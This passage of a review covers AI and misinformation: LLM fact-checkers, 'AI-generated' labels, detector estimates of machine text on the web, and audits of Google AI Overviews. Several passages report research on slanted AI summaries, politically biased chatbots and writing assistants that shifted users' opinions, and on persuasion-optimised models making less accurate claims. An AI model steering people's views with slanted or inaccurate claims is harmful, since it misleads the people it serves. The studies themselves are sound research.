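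A checker can also fail by doubting true statements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. It rejected 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false, leaving only 15% that it judged correctly. The share of false statements a checker catches is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy unless one also knows how many true statements it rejects.

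Both models are now outdated, but newer ones have the same difficulty with events after their training. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate their claims on a seven-point scale while posing as various American adults. On average, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. The gap was only 0.28 when it reported having no factual basis for judging the false claims.

The researchers then gave it a briefing on common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, plus a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false. The overall gap rose to 2.06 points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the briefing without the reminder, its gap on claims it knew nothing about halved, from 0.88 to 0.44, because it began to doubt true claims.

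People gained less from the full briefing. The gap between their belief in true claims and in false ones grew by 0.23 points, which could be chance. It grew by almost nothing on familiar claims and by 0.42 points on unfamiliar ones, where the 95% interval only just excludes zero. Their belief in true claims stayed the same, which is an advantage over teaching people to be suspicious.

A checker that can search the web can also look a claim up, but it then depends on the search results. In a data void, these may be copies of the falsehood.

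### What an "AI-generated" label does

Readers treat an "AI-generated" label partly as information about whether a text is true, although it only describes how the text was written. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label reduced belief in headlines and willingness to share them by about the same amount whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. In the first experiment the reduction was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for a "false" label.

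The second experiment helps explain why. The label made no clear difference when participants read that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It reduced belief when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. People apparently assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved.

Reducing belief in everything does more harm than good when most of what people read is true. In Stefkovics and Gere's survey, people doubted 43% of real items and 66% of fake ones. At those rates, in a hypothetical news feed with 95 true items and five false ones, they would doubt about 41 true items and three false ones. If they became more suspicious of everything, most of the additional items they doubted would be true.

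AI labels affect people's ratings of accuracy more than they affect people's opinions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Adding a label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but it didn't reduce support for it or make people more worried about misinformation in general. The sample is much better than the usual online panel, although everyone read about the same policy.

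According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 1,500 Americans messages about public policies for *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. The messages shifted participants' views by almost ten points. It made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, though most participants believed the label. Readers can apparently trust a text less and still accept its arguments.

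Labels may affect pictures differently from written arguments. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims those images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A picture often serves as evidence that something happened, so learning that a machine made it removes a reason to believe the claim, whereas an argument about college sports doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

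In the most worrying result, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made true science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, 433 people each rated eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because eight posts is a small sample and none of the other experiments found that labels made falsehoods more credible.

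Labels also have to be complete to be useful. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier research on fact-checking which found that when a platform labels only some false stories, people believe the unlabelled ones more. Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, so a platform that relies on them would miss some of it and mislabel some human writing.

### Slanted summaries and assistants

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether selection alone can sway readers. They showed 2,004 American adults mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. For each topic, every page listed the same twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results by GPT-4o, which had been instructed to emphasise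 only the benefits or only the harms.

The summaries of benefits raised approval by 0.38 points on a six-point attitude scale, and the summaries of harms lowered it by 0.40, so people who saw opposite summaries of the same results ended up almost 0.8 points apart. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but would matter across a search engine's users.

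The effects on plans and policy views were less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted both by about a third of a point, but summaries of benefits had effects small enough to be due to chance. Putting a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but this was clear only for summaries of harms. Participants who knew little about a topic, and those who trusted AI more, were more easily swayed by summaries of benefits.

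Participants answered the questions immediately after seeing the page, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted. The slant was also deliberate and complete. The training-data slants that Waight and colleagues measured are usually milder, so each answer would presumably sway a reader less, but they can affect everyone who asks in a given language.

Writing with a slanted assistant can also change people's opinions. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Both their texts and the opinions they reported afterwards moved towards that side. This may work differently from a summary, since people who accept a suggestion have in effect made the argument themselves. Fisher and colleagues later found that conversations with politically biased chatbots moved people's political opinions and decisions towards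 the chatbot's bias, even when that bias conflicted with their own party's views.

AI doesn't appear to be much more persuasive than people overall. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. If so, the main advantage of AI for a propagandist is that each message costs little.

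That average covers many systems that nobody had optimised for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues studied this optimisation in 2025, in large experiments where people discussed political issues with a range of models. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. This is probably because the persuasive models packed their answers with specific claims, and a model pushed to produce more claims will eventually run out of true ones. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for changing minds could therefore increase the misinformation it produces without intending to.

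### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

The same abilities can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a language model argued against those particular reasons. Their belief fell and stayed lower well after the conversation. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and so resist evidence.

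A conversation with a model has an advantage over a standard fact-check because the model can respond to what a person says and then to their objections. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a general article might address neither person's reasons.

Later work found the effect with other theories. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, especially among those who thought they were talking to a person. The review also cites Ji and Zhang, who found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this.

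These results differ from Gallegos and colleagues' finding that labels don't affect persuasion. Perhaps the source matters more when a message tells people they are wrong about something they care about. If so, a rule that requires labels on all AI text could weaken corrections while leaving ordinary political messages as persuasive as before. An experiment with both kinds of message could test this, but nobody seems to have run one.

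Taken with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, the debunking experiments suggest that whether persuasion by a model is harmful depends on which position it argues for and whether its evidence is true. In the debunking studies, researchers chose the position and targeted beliefs that were mostly false. A chatbot that argues for a false claim in the same way might also persuade people.

### From the experiment to ordinary reading

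In most of these experiments, people read what the researcher gave them. Online, they choose what to open, skip most of it, and often leave after a few seconds. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never start a conversation with a model that argues against it, and someone with no interest in raw milk may never see a summary that praises it.

The instructions also change how people read. A participant who has to rate a headline's accuracy is already thinking about accuracy, while someone scrolling through headlines may not be. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 13 of each participant's 20 claims were false, a far higher share than most people meet in daily life. Such tests could therefore overstate how often people recognise false text in ordinary reading. But participants usually also lack cues they would have at home, such as a familiar publisher's name or a friend's comment. Xu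 and colleagues used invented web addresses and unclickable links, so sceptical participants could not check the summary.

Most of the experiments also measure the effect of only one exposure, whereas a person may see AI answers every day for years. A five-minute experiment can't show whether small effects would add up over that time or cancel out because different answers lean in different directions.

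Audits of real products have the opposite limitation. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected answers that Google showed, but they say they can't tell whether readers believed the errors. They found that searches phrased as questions trigger these answers much more often than other searches, and suspect that people who search this way know less about the subject. If so, these are the people whom Xu, Dash and colleagues found easiest to sway with a favourable summary. To test this, researchers would need to vary the answers that people get to their own searches and ask them weeks later what they believe.

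## Measurements of machine-written text on the web

The amount of machine-written text on the web is hard to measure because few publishers say whether a model wrote their pages. Researchers therefore sample many pages, use a program to estimate whether a language model wrote each one, and try to allow for the program's mistakes.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Binoculars, an openly available program, starts with the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. Low perplexity alone is a poor sign of machine authorship, since some subjects leave a writer little choice of words. Binoculars therefore divides the perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions for the same passage are to another model. A low ratio means that the wording is more predictable than the passage required. This method needs no examples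 of machine text, but it also flags human texts that models have memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that its system, based on Binoculars, labelled a website hosting the Bible as machine-written.

Other detectors learn from labelled examples. The company Pangram made its open detector, Open Pangram, by training a small Llama model on human texts, texts by language models, and human texts edited by models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares Open Pangram with Binoculars. Each caught about 72% of the fully machine-written texts in a large English benchmark. Of the texts that people and models had written together, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%.

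Detectors also go out of date. He and Govindan's system worked well on websites they generated in 2025, but it missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector made no mistakes on 660 new machine-written posts and 660 old human pages, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore kept Binoculars and treated their results as lower bounds.

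### Correcting a raw count

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, name two statistics that anyone using a detector needs. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine texts that it misses. Sensitivity, the share of machine texts that it catches, is 100% minus the false-negative rate. The flagged pages in a sample are a mixture of correct and incorrect flags:

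flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 10% of pages, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 85%, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.85 − 0.01), or about 10.7%. The false positives and the missed pages nearly cancel out in this case. If the false-positive rate were 5% instead, the true share would be about 6%. Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 36% for Open Pangram in languages other than English. With that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share would be about 26%.

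The correction works for totals but can't identify which flags are wrong. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of websites are machine-written. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag almost one human site for every five machine-written ones, so about a sixth of its flags would be false even if it caught every machine-written site. Such mistakes matter a great deal to individual writers. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

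Error rates from a benchmark may not hold on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of the detector Open Pangram so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when almost any flag must be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of the pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, possibly because of website templates. Old pages therefore give a good estimate of the false positive rate, but there is no equivalent way to estimate sensitivity (the share of machine-written pages that are flagged), because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be machine-written.

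### About a quarter of the crawlable web

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that many developers use for training data. The snapshots were taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. They used a statistical model to correct for false positives and false negatives.

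In August 2026, an estimated 24% of the pages studied contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% among pages entirely in English and 17% among pages with no English. It was about 6% on both government and university sites, compared with 30% on .com sites.

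Machine text is also more common on sites with fewer links from important domains. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six groups by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the other domains that link to them. Machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which makes up 90% of domains. The researchers' examples of little-linked sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The two lowest-ranked groups together account for 79% of the growth since 2021.

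The published error range of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty. If detectors flag more pages each year, the cause could be that machine text is spreading or that people are starting to write more like machines. The statistical model assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, around the start of 2022. If the model instead assumes no change, the estimate rises to 27.7%, but the fit to the data is much worse. In a small pilot that allowed accuracy to keep changing, the estimate was between 9% and 22%.

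The second detector, Binoculars, also adds little. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, which is consistent with its failures on He and Govindan's newer sites. The 24% figure therefore depends largely on Open Pangram. The difference between well-linked and little-linked sites is better supported, since it appeared in every version of the full model that fitted the data reasonably well.

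### Why other counts differ

Other researchers have reported figures from 10% to 50%. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026 as machine-written, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

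Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive, at most one per website, and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published English websites as machine-written or machine-assisted. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and estimated that about 50% of new English articles were mainly machine-written, a share that had been steady since early 2025. He and Govindan classified whole websites, using 15 pages from each, and found that at least 21% of those archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written.

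| Study | What it counted | Latest period | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites in English | Mid-2025 | 35% |
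| Graphite | New articles in English | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Websites in English | January–July 2026 | At least 21% |

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the age of the pages measured. Pages written before 2022 are still online, so the machine-written share is lower for the whole web than for new pages. The two figures of 35% agree partly by chance, since one covers more than three years of dated pages and the other covers websites that were new in the first half of 2025. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carried a publication date, and these aren't a random sample of the web.

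Graphite's higher figure probably comes from the pages it sampled. It kept only articles with a date and a particular kind of markup, which publishers often add to help search engines. Such a sample may contain more marketing content than the web as a whole.

The gap between 33% and 10% is the hardest to explain because both figures describe English pages from the same archive and rely on Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for errors, but correcting for 1% false positives and a sensitivity of 72% would raise their 10% to only about 13%. They also included pages with very little main text, where detectors find less machine writing, and they seem to have used a stricter threshold, since they flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages if they hadn't first extracted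 the main text. They say this range "brackets" Pew's result of 10%, but the whole range is higher, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

Graphite's plateau also seems to conflict with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues report. If half of all new articles are machine-written, the machine-written share of the web will keep rising as new pages join or replace old ones, but this alone probably wouldn't nearly double the growth. Perhaps machine text has recently spread faster outside articles, such as on pages where plumbers and clinics describe their services. The sites that He and Govindan identified as machine-written included many such businesses.

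None of these figures is close to the 90% of online content that Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Human and AI writing are becoming harder to separate. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI for the outline, the first draft or the final edit, and studies draw the line in different places.

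### Tests for harm

Dolezal and colleagues asked 853 American adults about six harms that machine-written text might cause, then looked for each harm in 33 monthly samples of new websites. For each month, they measured the harm and the machine-written share of the sample, and checked whether the two rose or fell together.

| Expected change | People who agreed | Correlation with machine-written share | Statistically significant |
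|---|---|---|---|
| A narrower range of ideas | 61% | +0.47 | Yes |
| More false information | 65–75% | −0.19 | No |
| A more sanitised, cheerful tone | 72% | +0.56 | Yes |
| Fewer links to sources | 70% | −0.12 | No |
| Longer text with less content | 61% | −0.02 | No |
| A more uniform writing style | 83% | +0.24 | No |

(Dolezal and colleagues report 75% agreement on false information, but the three shares they give for that question add up to 110%.)

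To measure the range of ideas, the researchers converted each page into an embedding and calculated how similar the pages were to one another. The average similarity was 0.0701 among machine-written pages and 0.0526 among the others. The first figure is a third higher, but both are low on a scale where 1 means identical, so two random machine-written pages still have little in common. Tone differed more. Machine-written pages scored 0.70 for positive sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored 0.34.

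These comparisons of the two kinds of page are more convincing than the monthly correlations. The machine-written share rose throughout the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose, even for unrelated reasons. But the comparisons may also partly reflect what the pages are for. He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites, and a page that sells something is likely to sound cheerful whether a person or a machine wrote it.

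The test for falsehoods was the smallest. GPT-4o-mini picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online each looked for evidence on the claims from five pages. Some pages went to more than one person, so the test covered only about 200 different pages, or roughly six pages and at most 30 claims a month.

A sample of this size would miss even a large effect. Suppose 5% of claims on human-written pages are false and 10% on machine-written ones. As the machine-written share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. In a monthly sample of 30 claims, that is an increase from 1.5 false claims to about 2, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Dolezal and colleagues compared the two kinds of page directly for variety and tone, but they report no such comparison for errors.

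The method would also miss some kinds of falsehood. Checkers could mark a claim as lacking enough evidence, but only claims they refuted counted as errors. An invented date of birth for an obscure scientist would probably be marked as lacking evidence, since no reliable page gives the right one. The checkers searched the web, so they could have accepted an error that several sites had copied. A slanted page whose claims were all true would also have passed.

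The result is evidence against the idea that the web had filled up with obvious falsehoods by mid-2025, which many participants seem to have believed. But the test does not establish whether machine-written pages are less accurate than human ones, or by how much. People who seldom used AI, and those who disliked it, were more likely to expect all six harms.

### Newspapers and Wikipedia

Averages for the whole web include many pages that nobody relies on for facts. Newspapers and encyclopedias matter more, because search engines tend to rank them highly and other writers copy from them.

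Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. According to Visokay and colleagues' summary, a detector found signs of AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. According to the study's title, newspapers rarely disclosed this use. A local paper may be the only outlet that reports on a town council, so fewer other reports can contradict an error there than one in national news. The 9% figure measures AI use, not errors, and a detector can't tell whether an editor checked the article.

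Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors on newly created Wikipedia articles, with thresholds that flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged about 5% of the English articles created in August 2024, and a smaller share of the German, French and Italian ones. Subtracting the false positives leaves about 4% for English, which is a lower bound because the detectors also miss some machine text. These figures cover only new articles, so the share of the whole encyclopedia was much smaller. The data are also more than two years old.

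The situation is worse in some small-language editions of Wikipedia, where the main problem is machine translation. In 2025, the journalist Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had filled the Greenlandic edition with faulty machine translations. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, discovered this and asked Wikipedia to close the edition. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

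These are informal estimates, but detectors couldn't easily improve on them. In Visokay and colleagues' test of non-English detection, Open Pangram missed nearly two thirds of the machine text, even though the test covered widely spoken languages such as Chinese, German and Arabic. If a detector's sensitivity falls close to its false-positive rate, the correction formula divides by almost zero and the result is meaningless. Yet errors may do the most damage in small Wikipedia editions, because Wikipedia can make up much of the online text in a small language. A translation program trained on that text may learn the mistakes of earlier programs, and few speakers are available to correct them.

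### Whether more supply means more misinformation

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They point out that false stories were already abundant and easy to produce, yet most people see few of them because they get their news from established outlets. A small minority of people consume most misinformation, and they usually seek it out because it suits views they already hold. If attention and demand limit how much misinformation people consume, adding more false pages should make little difference. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better-written or personalised falsehoods would have much effect.

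Machine text is concentrated on sites that few others link to, which gives this argument some support. People who publish thousands of pages can't make other sites link to those pages, and many of the pages presumably have hardly any readers. Many are also harmless. A machine-written page about dog-walking in Louisville, for example, is misinformation only if it gets the facts wrong.

But links reduce exposure to machine text only modestly. A domain's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. By a rough calculation from Visokay and colleagues' figures, that person would find machine text on 16% to 21% of pages, compared with 24% if they picked pages at random. Real readers probably spend more of their time on a few popular sites, which would support the sceptics' case. Common Crawl leaves out most large social media platforms, so none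 of these figures covers what people read there.

Search engines and chatbots can also lead people to pages that they would never have found by following links. In a 2025 test by He and Govindan, 44% of 10,000 how-to article titles entered into Bing returned at least one top-ten result from a mostly machine-written site. Such sites ranked almost as high as others, with a median position of 12 among the top 20 results, compared with 11 for other sites. Some rankers tend to rank machine-written text higher, which might contribute to this, but the study didn't test why the pages ranked where they did.

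Graphite's results for Google support the sceptics more. In a separate study, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's results and 82% of those that ChatGPT cited. Graphite's *AI Content & Search* reports that pages with more than half of their text written by machines made up 12% of search results and tended to rank lower as the machine-written share rose. Graphite suspects that the growth in machine-written articles stopped because they ranked poorly.

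Google's search results include old articles as well as new ones, so it is fairer to compare the 14% of machine-written articles in those results with the total share on the English web than with the 50% among new articles. Google seems to favour human writing if the total share is 33%, but doesn't seem to filter out machine text at all if it is 10%. The detectors and samples differ too much to settle which figure is right.

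A site's reputation may not protect readers, because publishers can buy or reuse an old domain. Two thirds of the mostly machine-written sites in He and Govindan's search results had pages in the Internet Archive before 2023. One domain, CGS.org, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Old links to the nonprofit may still help the new owner's site rank higher in search results.

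The sceptics' argument is strongest for political rumours, where believers look for stories that confirm their views. It is weaker for someone who wants to know how long boiled eggs keep, since that person isn't looking for misinformation and will accept whatever answer the search engine or chatbot gives. Some publishers cater to this demand. For example, He and Govindan found 18 sites with the same advertising account and over 290,000 posts between them, each devoted to a narrow subject such as eggs and attributed to an invented author.

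Those posts compete with many good pages about boiled eggs. In a data void, new pages would face little competition, so their supply matters much more, even if no other site links to them.

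## Audits of accuracy and sourcing in AI search answers

Auditors test AI search products by asking them many questions. They measure accuracy by comparing each answer with a known correct one, and grounding by comparing it with the pages it cites.

### Checking claims against the cited pages

Xu and colleagues tested the grounding of Google's AI Overviews. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran all 55,393 of them in browsers with no search history. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches overall, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

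They then used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page supports it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The cited pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
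| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) |
| No cited page addresses it | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for Coachella |

4.1% of claims conflicted with at least one cited page, and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers collected. Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, so the checking seems sound.

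Missing text is a bigger problem, because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media or video sites. A claim taken from YouTube could therefore look unsupported. About 60% of the contradicted or unaddressed claims came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the total failure rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers saved the cited pages, which made correct overviews look wrong. The true rate is probably somewhat below 11%.

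The average overview contained about 13 claims, so even a low failure rate per claim affects many answers. But 42% of overviews had no failures, compared with the about 22% expected if failures were spread at random, so the failures cluster in particular answers. Overviews about health did best, with support for 94.8% of their claims.

### Right answers without support

Xu and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true. Oumi, an AI company, measured both accuracy and grounding at the request of *The New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

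The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But the cited sources didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

An answer can be correct without being grounded in the pages it cites. The model may state a fact from its training data and link to a page on the same subject that doesn't mention it, or it may use a page that Google supplied but the overview doesn't cite. An answer can also be scored this way because Oumi judged accuracy only on the question asked but judged support on every claim in the overview. If an overview gave the right opening year for a museum and then added an unsupported remark about the architect, it would count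 as correct but ungrounded.

Such an answer may be harmless, but a reader who follows the links can't tell it from an ungrounded answer that is wrong. A search engine can also find the right page and still give a wrong answer. In one of Oumi's tests, Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which listed Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but its overview said there was no record of his induction.

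Oumi found support for only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' audit. Part of the gap is probably due to Oumi's stricter test. Oumi compared claims with the passages that Google's links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of each page, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could fail Oumi's test. SimpleQA's questions are also unusually obscure, which may explain some of the difference.

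Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and intended them for models without web access. Google prefers its own corrected version, with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by only about 3%. A gap of three percentage points would still be large, since it is a third of the 9% error rate.

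Oumi also sells the technology behind its grounding checker, and its reported human check of that model covered only 25 accurate overviews. These weaknesses matter less when comparing the two rounds, as long as the method stayed the same. Longer answers from Gemini 3 could still explain some of the fall in grounding, because an answer with more claims is more likely to include an unsupported one.

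### How many errors an hour

Press coverage turned the 9% error rate into a count of wrong answers, with estimates as high as tens of millions an hour. The calculation is

errors per hour = searches per year × share with an overview × error rate ÷ 8,760

Google has said it handles more than five trillion searches a year. If every search produced an overview, a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, the figure is about 7 million.

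Other researchers found very different rates at which overviews appear. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found them on 51.5% of 5,000 searches meant to represent ordinary use, but on only 8.1% of trending searches. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found them on 67% of its test searches in the United States in 2025.

| Searches tested | Share with an overview | Implied errors per hour at 9% |
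|---|---|---|
| Trending, December 2025 (Grossman and colleagues) | 8.1% | 4 million |
| Trending, March–April 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% | 7 million |
| Ordinary use, December 2025 (Grossman and colleagues) | 51.5% | 26 million |
| Mixed sample, United States, 2025 (Aral and colleagues) | 67% | 34 million |

None of these shares is safe to apply to all searches. Half of Xu and colleagues' trending searches were about sports, and many had only two words. Two-word searches triggered an overview just 3.4% of the time. Aral and colleagues' sample leans toward searches that trigger overviews, since two thirds of it were questions. Wording can matter more than subject. Overviews appeared on 7.5% of Xu and colleagues' trending political searches, but on 93.8% of Grossman and colleagues' searches asking what a named politician was known for.

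The 9% error rate doesn't apply well to everyday searches either, because it comes from difficult trivia questions, while people often search for a website or a recipe. Errors may be rarer on such searches and more common on breaking news. The error rate and the share of searches that show an overview also depend on each other, because Google says it shows overviews only when it has high confidence in their quality. Multiplying an error rate for trivia by an overview rate for sports searches therefore doesn't give an accurate figure for either kind of search.

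Google's AI overviews could still plausibly produce on the order of millions of errors an hour. Even if only 1% of overviews were wrong and they appeared on 13.7% of searches, Google would produce nearly 800,000 wrong answers an hour. Tens of millions is possible, but only if the error rate and the share of searches with overviews are both high across ordinary searches, which nobody has shown.

### Which sources the answers cite

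Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Google's overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although Google describes the overviews' sources as "top web results". Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages and found that, on average, only 18% of those listed by either the overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. The overlap between the overviews and Google's chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 11%.

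Studies disagree on whether AI overviews cite more credible sources than ordinary search. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited low-credibility sites more often. Xu and colleagues found that overview sources were more credible on average, scoring 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for first-page results.

Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that evaluates media outlets, and combined its medium and low ratings into one "low credibility" group. The ratings covered only 18.7% of the domains in AI answers and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about the roughly four fifths of domains that had no rating, which presumably include many shops, hospitals and hobby sites.

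Xu and colleagues used a score that combines several sets of expert and public ratings and covered 60.5% of overview citations and 51.8% of first-page links. Their comparison may favor the overviews, because social media and video sites supplied 41.4% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the overview citations. Their first pages also contained about 41 links each, whereas Grossman and colleagues counted about nine ordinary results per search. Xu and colleagues seem to have included links from elsewhere on the page, such as boxes of videos and social media posts. The overviews could therefore have better sources than the first page as a whole, but not better sources than the main results.

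Grossman and colleagues' data suggest that the difference is small. For searches about politicians, they used the same ratings as Aral and colleagues, which covered about half of the sources. Sites with medium or low credibility made up 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews, 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. So Gemini's sources look somewhat less credible than those in ordinary search, but the evidence that the overviews' sources are less credible is weak.

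Which sources Gemini cites depends partly on publishers' decisions. Google lets websites block the use of their content for Gemini. In Grossman and colleagues' main test, Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that had done so, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*. The block doesn't apply to overviews, but they also cited sites that block Gemini less often than ordinary search did.

Better sources wouldn't necessarily produce better-grounded answers. In Xu and colleagues' data, the correlation between source quality and grounding was only about 0.05. A model can misread a good page or add something that isn't on it.

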